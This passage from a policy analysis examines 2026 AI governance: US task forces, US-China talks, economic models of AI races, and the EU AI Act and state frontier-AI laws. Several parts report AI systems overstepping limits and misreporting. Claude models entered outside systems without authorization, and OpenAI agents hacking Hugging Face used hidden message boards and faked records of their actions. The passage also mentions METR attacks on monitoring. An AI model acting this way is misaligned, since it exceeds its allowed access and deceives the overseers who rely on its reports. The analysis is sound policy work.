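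Vance now sits on Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Under its charter, it must plan for AI-enabled threats while preventing "overregulation". At its first meeting it assigned a risk study to the president's science advisory council, which will consult experts including Nobel laureates (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*).

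This is the administration's most formal use of risk forecasting so far, but there are reasons to doubt it will change much. Sacks, who helped stop the May order, leads the council. Clayton rejected a pause on September 30, before the task force existed. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he said consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with AI's harms, and he compared AI to aviation, where America promoted the industry and safety together. The comparison doesn't help his case much, because American aviation safety depends on binding certification of aircraft and pilots. Bessent called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*.

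Forecasts may have had more influence on legislators' drafts. Representative Trahan's November outline would require disclosures about recursive self-improvement, which is central to the AI Futures Project's scenario. But many developers have also warned about it, so the forecasts may not be why the outline includes that requirement.

### Why did Mythos matter more?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware reported that it had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. The announcement alarmed officials and helped turn the White House toward safety measures, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Fortune (2026) also linked the push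 for government vetting to growing concern in the banking industry. Within about two months, the administration, which had opposed federal oversight, had a framework for testing models before release.

Incidents also influenced policy. In the September accord, the companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. This wording followed disclosures by three signatories, including four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without authorization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

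The timing and the reporting are strong evidence that Mythos influenced the June order. A link between the incidents and the accord is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly the wording and the sequence of events.

A software vulnerability is much easier to act on than a forecast. An engineer can confirm that the vulnerability exists, a bank can check whether its own systems have it, and an agency that protects government networks knows it is responsible for responding. A forecast that AI may automate research in a few years gives none of them an obvious immediate task.

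Testing Mythos was also a success for safety research, because it showed Anthropic the danger before a general release. Evaluations like this seem to have moved officials more than estimates of dates. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's leaders reportedly told the White House in March that the system was an "unstoppable weapon". But Anthropic has its own interests, including the attention such a claim brings, which is a good reason to let outsiders check the claim.

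Relying on demonstrations can also leave governments unprepared for dangers that are harder to demonstrate. Most of the measures that followed Mythos concerned cybersecurity, the danger officials had just seen. The danger from a model that hides its intentions from its developer may not be demonstrated as clearly until the model does serious damage.

### Britain and India

Britain has no leading AI developer of its own, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. British ministers therefore have no national lead to defend, and when they weigh regulation against competition, they worry more about losing investment and access to American models. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported, citing Labour sources, that the government had delayed its AI bill partly to align with the Trump administration, and that ministers did not want to make Britain less attractive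 to AI companies.

Britain instead sought influence by making itself useful. Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised in January 2025 to test and understand AI before regulating it. AISI does this testing, and its knowledge of unreleased models lets Britain, which has no frontier company, take part in decisions about them. CAISI chose to assess Kimi K3 with AISI, which suggests that the Americans value AISI's expertise. But AISI lost early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, which shows how fragile this influence is.

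Starmer's promise also had no end point. AISI kept testing models, but the government did not announce what finding would trigger a law. His successor, Andy Burnham, put international agreement before domestic legislation. This order is defensible because one country's law would do little about models built elsewhere, but it also means that the timing of British legislation can depend on other governments.

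India's voluntary AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 address forecasts of harm more directly, by calling for risk assessments based on evidence of actual harm in India. They also call for a national database of AI incidents. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", which means that, other things being equal, the government should prefer responsible innovation to caution. India is mainly concerned about missing AI's economic benefits, not about being overtaken by a rival. Relying on evidence of actual harm should work well for common harms such as fraud, which leave plenty of evidence. It gives much less protection against a rare disaster, which the database would record only afterwards.

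### What did the United States and China agree?

The race argument would be much weaker if China accepted the same limits as the United States. Trump ruled out such shared limits before he met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with talks due in November (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). Trump said afterwards that America would not be "putting on brakes".

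The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported more broadly that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

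The two accounts are compatible, but Voice of America reported that the military promise Bessent described appeared in no written statement after the talks. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance or what counts as a major military action. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that idea to other weapons.

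None of these accounts mentions a limit on training more capable models or any joint safety testing. Bessent said that the two countries would keep competing for technological advantage and that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

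## What do economic models predict about binding safety rules?

The case for binding rules assumes that competing developers take fewer precautions than the danger warrants. Formal models help show when this is likely, when a rule would fix it, and when a rule would do harm. None of the models below uses data on what developers did after a rule took effect.

### A worked game

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Two developers race to build a powerful AI system, and each chooses to be careful or careless. The winner gets 100 unless there is a catastrophe, in which case there is no prize and each developer loses 100. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A careless developer beats a careful one 80% of the time because it skips tests and finishes sooner. A catastrophe follows 5% of the time if the winner was careful and 20% if it was careless.

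If both are careful, each has a 47.5% chance of winning safely (half of 95%) and a 5% chance of losing 100. Each therefore has an expected payoff of 47.5 − 5 = 42.5. The same method gives the other payoffs.

| Expected payoff to a developer | If its rival is careful | If its rival is careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is careful | 42.5 | 2 |
| It is careless | 47 | 20 |

Each company does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both are careless and get 20 each. If both were careful, they would get 42.5 each, and the risk of catastrophe would be 5% instead of 20%. A rule that makes both careful therefore helps both. This could explain why a company would ask for a law requiring precautions that it doesn't take on its own.

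To make developers careful, the rule's expected penalty must exceed what they gain from carelessness. A developer gains 4.5 by being careless when its rival is careful and 18 when its rival is careless, so an expected penalty above 18 makes care the better choice in both cases. If the regulator catches only one violation in three, the fine has to exceed 54.

The result also depends on how much the developers would lose in a catastrophe. Against a careful rival, switching to carelessness raises a developer's expected prize by 16.5 and the chance of catastrophe by 12 percentage points. If each developer would lose between 137.5 and 700, that switch isn't worthwhile, so two careful developers will stay careful. But two careless ones will also stay careless, because neither wants to slow down alone. Assurance may be enough in this range, for example if outside evaluators can confirm that the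 rival is careful. If the loss is above 700, care is better whatever the rival does, and no rule is needed.

These are costs to the developers, not to the public, and they may be too low to make a company careful because there is a limit to what it can lose.

### How do rivals change the danger?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as how quickly it could finish without safety precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

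A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore prefers to stay behind only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With the same lead and full enmity, the chance is 80%.

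More teams also make the race more dangerous, because the leader's average lead shrinks and a smaller lead means less safety. If capabilities are spread randomly and evenly over some range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of that range with two teams but only a sixth with five. The danger is greatest when teams differ little in skill, because cutting precautions then decides who wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a related 2026 result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

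In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, average risk rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. If this holds for real companies, laws that make developers disclose what their models can do could increase the risk.

### Can developers restrain themselves?

The teams in that model choose their safety level once, but real developers can watch their rivals and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (top speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

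The firms can race, which means always going at top speed. They can also pace, which roughly means that the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up, then advances with it. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and λ the risk of disaster per unit of time when the frontier is ahead of safety. In the simplest case, where λ is constant, there are three possibilities:

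- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

Suppose α = 2 and β = 1. If safety knowledge advances at half of top speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so firms facing a risk of 0.3 will race. If it advances at 90% of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms facing the same risk can pace. The units are arbitrary, but the example shows that faster safety research, besides reducing danger directly, leaves firms with less to gain from racing ahead of it. This is a reason to fund safety research with or without a law.

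The middle case resembles the part of the worked game where assurance is enough, so a binding rule could help simply because each firm would expect the other to obey. The argument for a rule is stronger when the risk is low enough that firms always race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own lost profits, so a risk too small to restrain them can still be much too large for everyone else.

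Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Suppose rivals see a firm's new capabilities only at deployment, six months after the firm develops them. If safety knowledge advances at half of top speed, a firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of top-speed work before anyone can respond. At moderate risk, pacing fails if this delay is too long, but at high enough risk it holds however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking internal research.

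Information about rivals therefore helps in this model but does harm in the one by Armstrong and colleagues. This is mainly because teams in the Armstrong model choose only once, so they can use the information to decide how much safety to give up but can't respond later if a rival breaks an understanding. Frontier developers release models every few months and react to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems closer to reality. That favors disclosure rules, especially ones that cover models a company uses only internally.

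### When could a rule do harm?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that regulation can reduce welfare if the danger is low or the race is long. The paper simulates a population of developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Developers who skip precautions are faster by a factor *s*, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

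When the prize is large and close, two safe developers split it. Two unsafe ones also split it, but they get it *s* times as fast and keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Safety is better for the group if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behavior spreads only at a higher level of risk, *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the results are:

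| Chance of a setback | What is best for the group | What developers end up doing | Effect of a safety rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Taking risks | Taking risks | Harmful, because it slows useful innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Safety | Taking risks | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Safety | Safety | Little or none |

With more than two developers in each race, a rule helps over a wider range of risks, because an unsafe developer is more likely to win. When the prize is far away, developers earn most of their money from each round of products, and safe behavior usually spreads without help. At fairly low risk, it can spread too far, and closer monitoring then lowers welfare.

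The 33% cutoff shouldn't reassure anyone about frontier AI, because welfare here is the developers' own average payoff. Han and colleagues also tested setbacks that hit the other racers, but if a disaster could kill people outside the race, safety would be worthwhile at a much lower risk. The model is more useful for showing that the right rule depends on how close the prize is, but forecasters still disagree about when the most powerful systems will arrive.

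*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players couldn't be sure when it would end. Falling behind drove players to make unsafe choices. If companies behave the same way, a regulator should watch the laggards as closely as the leader, though players in an experiment have much less at stake than a company.

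### Could safety standards drive developers out of the market?

A rule can also fail because companies respond by doing less safety work of their own, or by leaving. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this for everyday harms, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a canceled booking. In the paper's setup, one company provides an AI model to several competing firms. It first decides how much to spend making the model safer, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

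Without a rule, the provider may spend too little on safety, because its safety work benefits every firm but the negotiated fees pay it for only part of that benefit. A subsidy or a legal minimum could help.

In the model, a legal minimum for the provider doesn't reduce total safety work, but it may not increase it either. Suppose, for illustration, that each firm wants 100 units of safety, the provider supplies 60, and the firm adds 40. If a law makes the provider supply 80, the firm adds only 20 and the total is still 100. The total rises only if the legal minimum exceeds 100. A lower minimum can still be worthwhile, because the provider does the work once for all the firms. A legal minimum for the finished product works more directly, since neither the provider nor the firms can meet it by shifting work to the other.

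A minimum safety standard that is too strict raises costs until firms stop using the AI model or its provider leaves the market. Politicians who fear overregulation can fairly cite this result, but it doesn't show what level would be too strict for any real company. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes perfect enforcement. In a similar economic model by Laufer and colleagues, which has a single firm and simpler costs, a weak safety rule can reduce safety. The reassuring result about investment may therefore depend on details of the market.

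### Does cheaper computing power make AI safer?

Even without a safety standard, governments can influence an AI race by subsidizing chips, taxing them or restricting their sale, all of which change the price of computing power. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examine how these price changes affect safety when developers divide the computing power they buy between performance and safety.

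In this model, better performance raises the chance of winning but can make a system harder to keep safe. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, it multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(α − θβ), where α is how strongly safety improves with computing power, β is how strongly performance improves with it, and θ is how much harder better performance makes safety. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds of avoiding a disaster start at 9 to 1, a 90% chance. Doubling both kinds of spending lowers that chance to about 88% if θ is 1.5 and raises it to about 91% if θ is 0.5.

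When developers are identical, more expensive computing power therefore improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, so we can't tell from this economic model whether a tax on chips would improve safety.

A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can't keep up and it can concentrate on safety. This works only if the size of the prize is fixed. If higher performance also increases the developer's profit, it may keep pursuing performance even without a rival.

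A smaller subsidy can raise the overall risk if it goes to a developer only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rival, because the rival may cut more corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them. The claims are still a good reason not to assume that backing the most careful company makes the race safer.

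### Who should give up computing power for safety?

A law could require developers to spend more of their computing power on safety research. That power would have to come from serving customers or from research on more capable models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares these two sources in a scenario where one company's AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers.

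Taking computing power from customers reduces the services they get now but doesn't delay new AI models. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also delays better AI models and the extra computing power customers could have once capability research is finished. In the economic model, halving capability research's share of computing power adds a delay of only 4.1 months, because research speed depends on the square root of computing power and the supply of chips keeps growing.

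Customers should give up the power if they could use more than 63.5% of the company's computing power after the 18 months, because a delay in finishing would then hurt them more than the lost services. Below 63.5%, some of the power should also come from capability research. Gan finds that this threshold rises if customers have already given up a lot, because each further cut hurts them more.

The case for slowing capability research also depends on how much computing power it already uses. If its share is above about 64%, slowing it causes little delay, and it should contribute whatever computing power customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. This points toward slowing capability research, although the 73% includes free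 users and the company's internal use.

Gan also recommends doing the safety work early, because what researchers learn then reduces every later risk. In the main example, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58% if the company spreads the extra safety research evenly, and to 51% if it does most of the work early. By this reasoning, the vague timing of OpenAI's 20% pledge was a serious flaw.

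The catastrophe probabilities are assumptions. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and also tried 25%, in which case early safety work reduced the probability to 14%. The assumed effect of safety research comes from the same example, so the improvement from 75% to 51% is not evidence of what a real law would achieve. The 63.5% threshold doesn't depend on the starting probability, but it depends heavily on how customers value computing power. Under two other plausible assumptions, the threshold is 43% or more than 100%. If it is more than 100%, research should always contribute.

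### What do the models leave out?

Most of these models assume that a rule covers everyone in the race. If a law in the worked game binds an American developer but not a foreign one, the American developer has to be careful and has an expected payoff of 2, while its careless rival has an expected payoff of 47 and wins 80% of the time. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 20% to 17%. Jensen and colleagues note that countries may regulate too little for this reason.

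But this result depends on how much the rule slows the American developer. If the foreign rival won only 60% of the time, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 14%, and the American developer's expected payoff would be 24, more than the 20 it gets when both are careless. A rule that slows a developer only slightly can be worth having even if nobody else adopts it. Jensen and colleagues also describe work by Stafford and Trager in which a leader can try to end the race by sharing some technology with a laggard that agrees to drop out, though this works only if the two aren't too close in capability.

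Gan's scenario has one company and represents its rivals only as a 12-month limit on any delay, so rivals can't speed up in response to the rule. Fudenberg and Koh model that response, but they treat the players as firms. They suggest their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where the players would have military goals as well as profits.

Safety work that also makes a model more capable could weaken the incentive to be careless. In the worked game, if such work reduced a careless developer's chance of beating a careful one from 80% to below about 64%, both would choose to be careful without any rule. The danger is that the same work brings powerful systems closer. Fudenberg and Koh don't model such work, because they assume safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed whatever the companies do.

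Gan modeled a regulator that sets rules before knowing how productive safety research will be. When safety work didn't raise capability, this uncertainty added at most 0.15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe in the main example. When it did, a rule chosen in advance could be up to 5.9 points worse than one chosen with full knowledge, because a better-informed regulator would have required more safety work. A regulator would also have to define what counts as safety research. Otherwise, a developer could meet a legal minimum with commercially useful work it would have done anyway, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

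## What changed in safety work where AI rules became binding?

Binding laws have begun to provide evidence about these predictions. Developers of the most capable models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025 and under California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, so until then they can affect companies only as they prepare to comply. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders examine much more of their work than before, but SB 53 required very little of that access. The EU AI Act's contribution is harder to determine.

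### What would show that a law worked?

To measure a law's effect, we need to know what the same developers would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, so economists usually compare companies the law covers with similar ones it doesn't, before and after it starts. In an invented example, covered developers report tests for dangerous abilities with 60% of their releases before a law and 80% after, while uncovered developers go from 20% to 35%. Reporting rose by 20 percentage points among covered developers and 15 among the others, so the law's estimated effect is 5 percentage points.

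This method assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the law, and that the law changed nothing for the uncovered group. If 10 of the uncovered developers' 15 points came from copying practices the law had made normal, they would have improved by only 5 points without the law. The law's effect on the covered developers would then be 15 points, three times the estimate.

Almost no group in frontier AI is unaffected by binding rules. An American developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must follow the AI Act. The three state laws are similar enough to work as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as nationwide, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty,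 2026). British users mostly get the same models and can read the same safety reports, although Parliament has passed no such law.

Timing doesn't show whether the laws caused changes in safety work either, because the laws arrived while models were becoming much more capable and officials more worried. If a developer tested its models more carefully in autumn 2026, the reason might have been SB 53, or it might have been that OpenAI's agents had just hacked Hugging Face.

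Comparing different kinds of safety work within the same company is more practical. If a law is driving the work, the practices it requires should grow faster than the ones it leaves optional.

### What the laws require

SB 53 mainly requires developers to explain what they do. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators, and manages models that only its own staff use. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

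With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. It must also send a confidential summary of any assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for developers' tests or safeguards. It requires them only to describe whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). A company with weak tests can therefore comply by describing them accurately.

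New York and Illinois borrowed most of California's language. The EU rules are broader, and developers usually meet them by following the Code of Practice.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
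| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Strictest duties above 10²⁵, or if the Commission designates a smaller model |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Outside checks | Developer discloses any it used | Developer discloses any it used | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
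| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York weakened its law after the governor signed the original in December 2025. An amendment she signed on March 27, 2026 added the revenue threshold and brought the definitions closer to California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

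The state laws' computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the EU's strictest duties. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's tracker listed only three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Around fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the EU's strictest duties would apply to about six times as many models. These are outside estimates, and only the developers know the true figures. If the estimates are roughly right, many leading models fall outside the state laws, and their developers publish safety reports for other reasons.

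The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed and are implementing the Code.

The Code calls for outside evaluation of the most capable models, but developers can skip this if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or if they can't find suitable evaluators. Developers must give evaluators "appropriate" access, which could mean anything from ordinary prompting to full access to a model's internals. Charnock and colleagues designed their three access levels partly because the Code doesn't explain what "appropriate" means in practice.

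Since passing the AI Act, the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay does not directly affect enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

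### Why did only Illinois keep the audit?

California nearly required audits too. In July 2025 legislators amended SB 53 to require yearly outside audits starting in 2030, which would have given the small AI-auditing industry time to grow. They had removed the requirement by September. The committee's analysis lists the removal among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and withheld assessments of internal models from the public.

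An earlier version of New York's bill also required an audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that this requirement was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Lawmakers also removed a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk, according to CSIS.

In Illinois, the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. But Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 with the audit requirement intact. The two companies' support probably made it easier to resist the trade groups. It also undercut the claim that an audit was unworkable, because two leading developers were telling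 legislators they could accept one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sensibly protects the auditor's independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and anything else reasonably necessary, although the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. The copy it must send to the state is also redacted, so the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue without seeing everything the auditor saw.

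The audit checks whether a company follows the act, which includes following its own framework, but does not independently test the company's models. If a company promises in its framework to test every model for help with biological weapons, the auditor must check that the tests took place, but needn't repeat them or judge whether they were hard enough. The auditor has nothing to check if the company promises only that it "may also solicit external expert input", an example that the NYU center quotes.

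The Illinois act's yearly audit is also slow for companies that release a model every few months. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. They recommend combining periodic audits with automated monitoring and with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, neither of which the act requires.

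### Anthropic and OpenAI before and after SB 53

The table compares the two companies' practices with what SB 53 asks of a developer whose models it covers.

| Practice | Before 2026 | In 2026 | Does SB 53 require it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Both companies had published one since 2023 | Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally and explained why | Yes, but the company chooses most of its promises |
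| Test results at release | Both published system cards for most major models | Both continued to publish them | Yes, as a summary |
| Outside evaluation | A team that later became METR tested GPT-4 in 2023; AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 | METR listed six evaluations, reviews and stress tests at Anthropic and two at OpenAI by early November | No, only disclosure of how far outsiders took part |
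| Incidents | Both reported criminals' misuse of their models | OpenAI let outsiders publish findings on the Hugging Face attack; Anthropic disclosed four cases of Claude models entering outside systems without authorization | Only for severe harm or some kinds of deception, and in confidence |

The biggest change was in outside evaluation, which SB 53 leaves optional. This suggests SB 53 was not the main cause. The EU Code is harder to rule out, because both companies signed it and it calls for outside evaluation. But METR's attacks on internal monitoring and the six-day investigation at OpenAI went well beyond an ordinary test of a new model. The Hugging Face attack and the criticism that followed seem to explain the investigation more directly.

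Access also worsened in one important case. AISI could not test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September 2026, when both SB 53 and the EU's enforcement powers were in force. Neither law gives a British institute a right to test American models.

The Hugging Face attack also shows how narrow California's incident rule is. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
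- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The last category excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the rule on deception could plausibly apply. OpenAI's agents used unauthorized message boards and faked records of their own actions, but lawyers could dispute whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. Legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that caused harm, which excluded near misses. Safety researchers can learn a lot from near misses because they happen more often than disasters.

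Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed one. The state will begin publishing anonymized summaries in 2027. Until then, nobody outside government can compare how many serious incidents developers disclosed publicly with how many they reported to the state.

### Did legislators mostly copy existing practice?

The stricter state proposals failed, and there is strong evidence that the ones that became law mostly mirrored what companies already did. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, though not all of them reported consistently. CSIS compared nine state bills, company proposals and international documents, and found that every one included a safety framework, risk assessment, risk reduction and some form of publication.

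The similarity came partly from changes to the bills. Legislators tended to remove binding duties that companies opposed, such as compulsory audits and a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk. Leading developers had already promised in Seoul to withhold such models, but a law would have made that promise enforceable. CSIS thinks industry opposition is a likely reason the ban was dropped. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills CSIS examined includes that requirement.

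Companies and lawmakers also influenced each other. Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law while legislators were debating theirs, and then supported SB 53. Some experts were involved in more than one of these efforts. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and later led the group that wrote the EU Code's technical risk measures. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University worked on both the Code and the California report behind SB 53. A close match between law and practice therefore doesn't show which came first. Some companies may have published frameworks because they expected a law.

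Writing a practice into law can still matter, because a company can no longer quietly drop it. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires companies to explain major changes to their frameworks. It also requires them to send quarterly summaries about internal models to a state office that previously had no right to receive them. This may be the law's most useful new duty, since a company's most dangerous model may be one the public never sees. The summaries are confidential, so outside researchers gain nothing from them directly.

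### Did the laws raise the laggards and stop retreats?

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, examined seven companies and found that only three reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. CSIS cites this result as a reason to turn voluntary frameworks into law.

xAI is the clearest candidate for a laggard that the law improved. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. If SB 53 had been in force, that would probably have been a violation, since xAI would have had to publish its risk assessments by the day of the release. But xAI published a model card in August 2025, before Newsom had even signed SB 53. The EU's duties had started on August 2, and researchers had publicly criticized the missing report, so either could have been the reason.

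California's law doesn't cover most of the other laggards. The three lowest scorers in the study by Stelling and colleagues were Magic, Naver and Cohere, and Epoch AI's list showed none of them with a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU's lower threshold can cover more of them. France's Mistral AI, which had no published framework when SaferAI did its study, signed the EU Code. Under the Code, developers of models with systemic risk give their frameworks to the AI Office, so a laggard could improve a lot without the public seeing it.

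SB 53 makes it easier to notice when a company weakens its safety commitments, but it doesn't prevent the company from doing so. The law lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes a justification. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and published a long justification, which it might well have done without the law. xAI weakened its promise on outside testing in August 2025, before the law took effect. It would now have to explain a similar change if the change was material.

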